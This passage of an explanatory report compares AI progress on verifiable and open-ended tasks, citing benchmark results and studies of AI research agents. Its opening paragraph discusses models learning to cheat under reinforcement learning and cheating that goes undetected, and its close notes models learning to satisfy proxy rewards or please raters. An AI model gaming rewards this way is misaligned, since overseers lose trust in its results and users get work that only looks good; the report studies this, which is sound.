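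Developers may be able to train this behaviour out. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, argues that if a model can learn that a right answer is good, it can also learn, in the same way, that flagrant cheating is bad. The low rates for some models in Gray Swan's tests support this. But developers can only penalise cheating they detect. The reply also presents future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a larger part as the greater concern.

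### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. They note that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks. In their own project, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier agents, although the agents had completed the engineering. The agents worked on only two research questions, so the result is weak evidence of how often such agents would fail.

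The best evidence that progress on verifiable tasks does extend to judged work is the Remote Labor Index, where the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Models' rankings on different benchmarks are also strongly correlated, which suggests that abilities tend to improve together. Neither finding shows that training on verifiable rewards caused the improvement, because developers also changed the models' size, data and other training. A more direct test would be to train copies of one current model with and without verifiable rewards, then have people judge their freelance work.

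It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than scores on the Remote Labor Index, but 10 points on one test is not the same amount of progress as 10 points on the other. Tests also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

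Performance also varies widely within technical work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI figures in which agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Being able to check a result evidently does not make a task easy. A task's length, its unfamiliarity and the number of decisions it requires before feedback may explain part of the gap that Kapoor and colleagues attribute to open-endedness.

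### Lack of ability and lack of an agreed score

An agent that does badly on open-ended work may lack the ability, or there may be no agreed way to score its output. The training-method test is a clear case of missing ability, because the trained models' performance was measurable and the agents' techniques fell short of the human one.

A task that only people can judge can also reveal a lack of ability. If several experts independently reject a paper because its experiment does not support its conclusion, they are applying a shared standard and can point to the error. Their agreement is better evidence if they do not know whether a person or a machine wrote the paper.

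Sometimes people agree on how to score a task but have to wait for the result. Clinical trials can show whether a new drug helps patients, for example, but they take years. A developer who needs rewards sooner might use a chemist's opinion or a computer model's prediction instead, and the agent would then learn to satisfy that substitute.

Other tasks have no agreed standard. Two editors may read the same novel closely, discuss it and still disagree about whether it is good, because one cares more about plot and the other about style. They could agree to average their ratings, but a low average would not show that the novelist lacked ability. An AI model trained to raise that average would learn to write to those two editors' tastes, much as a model can learn to please the voters on a preference leaderboard.
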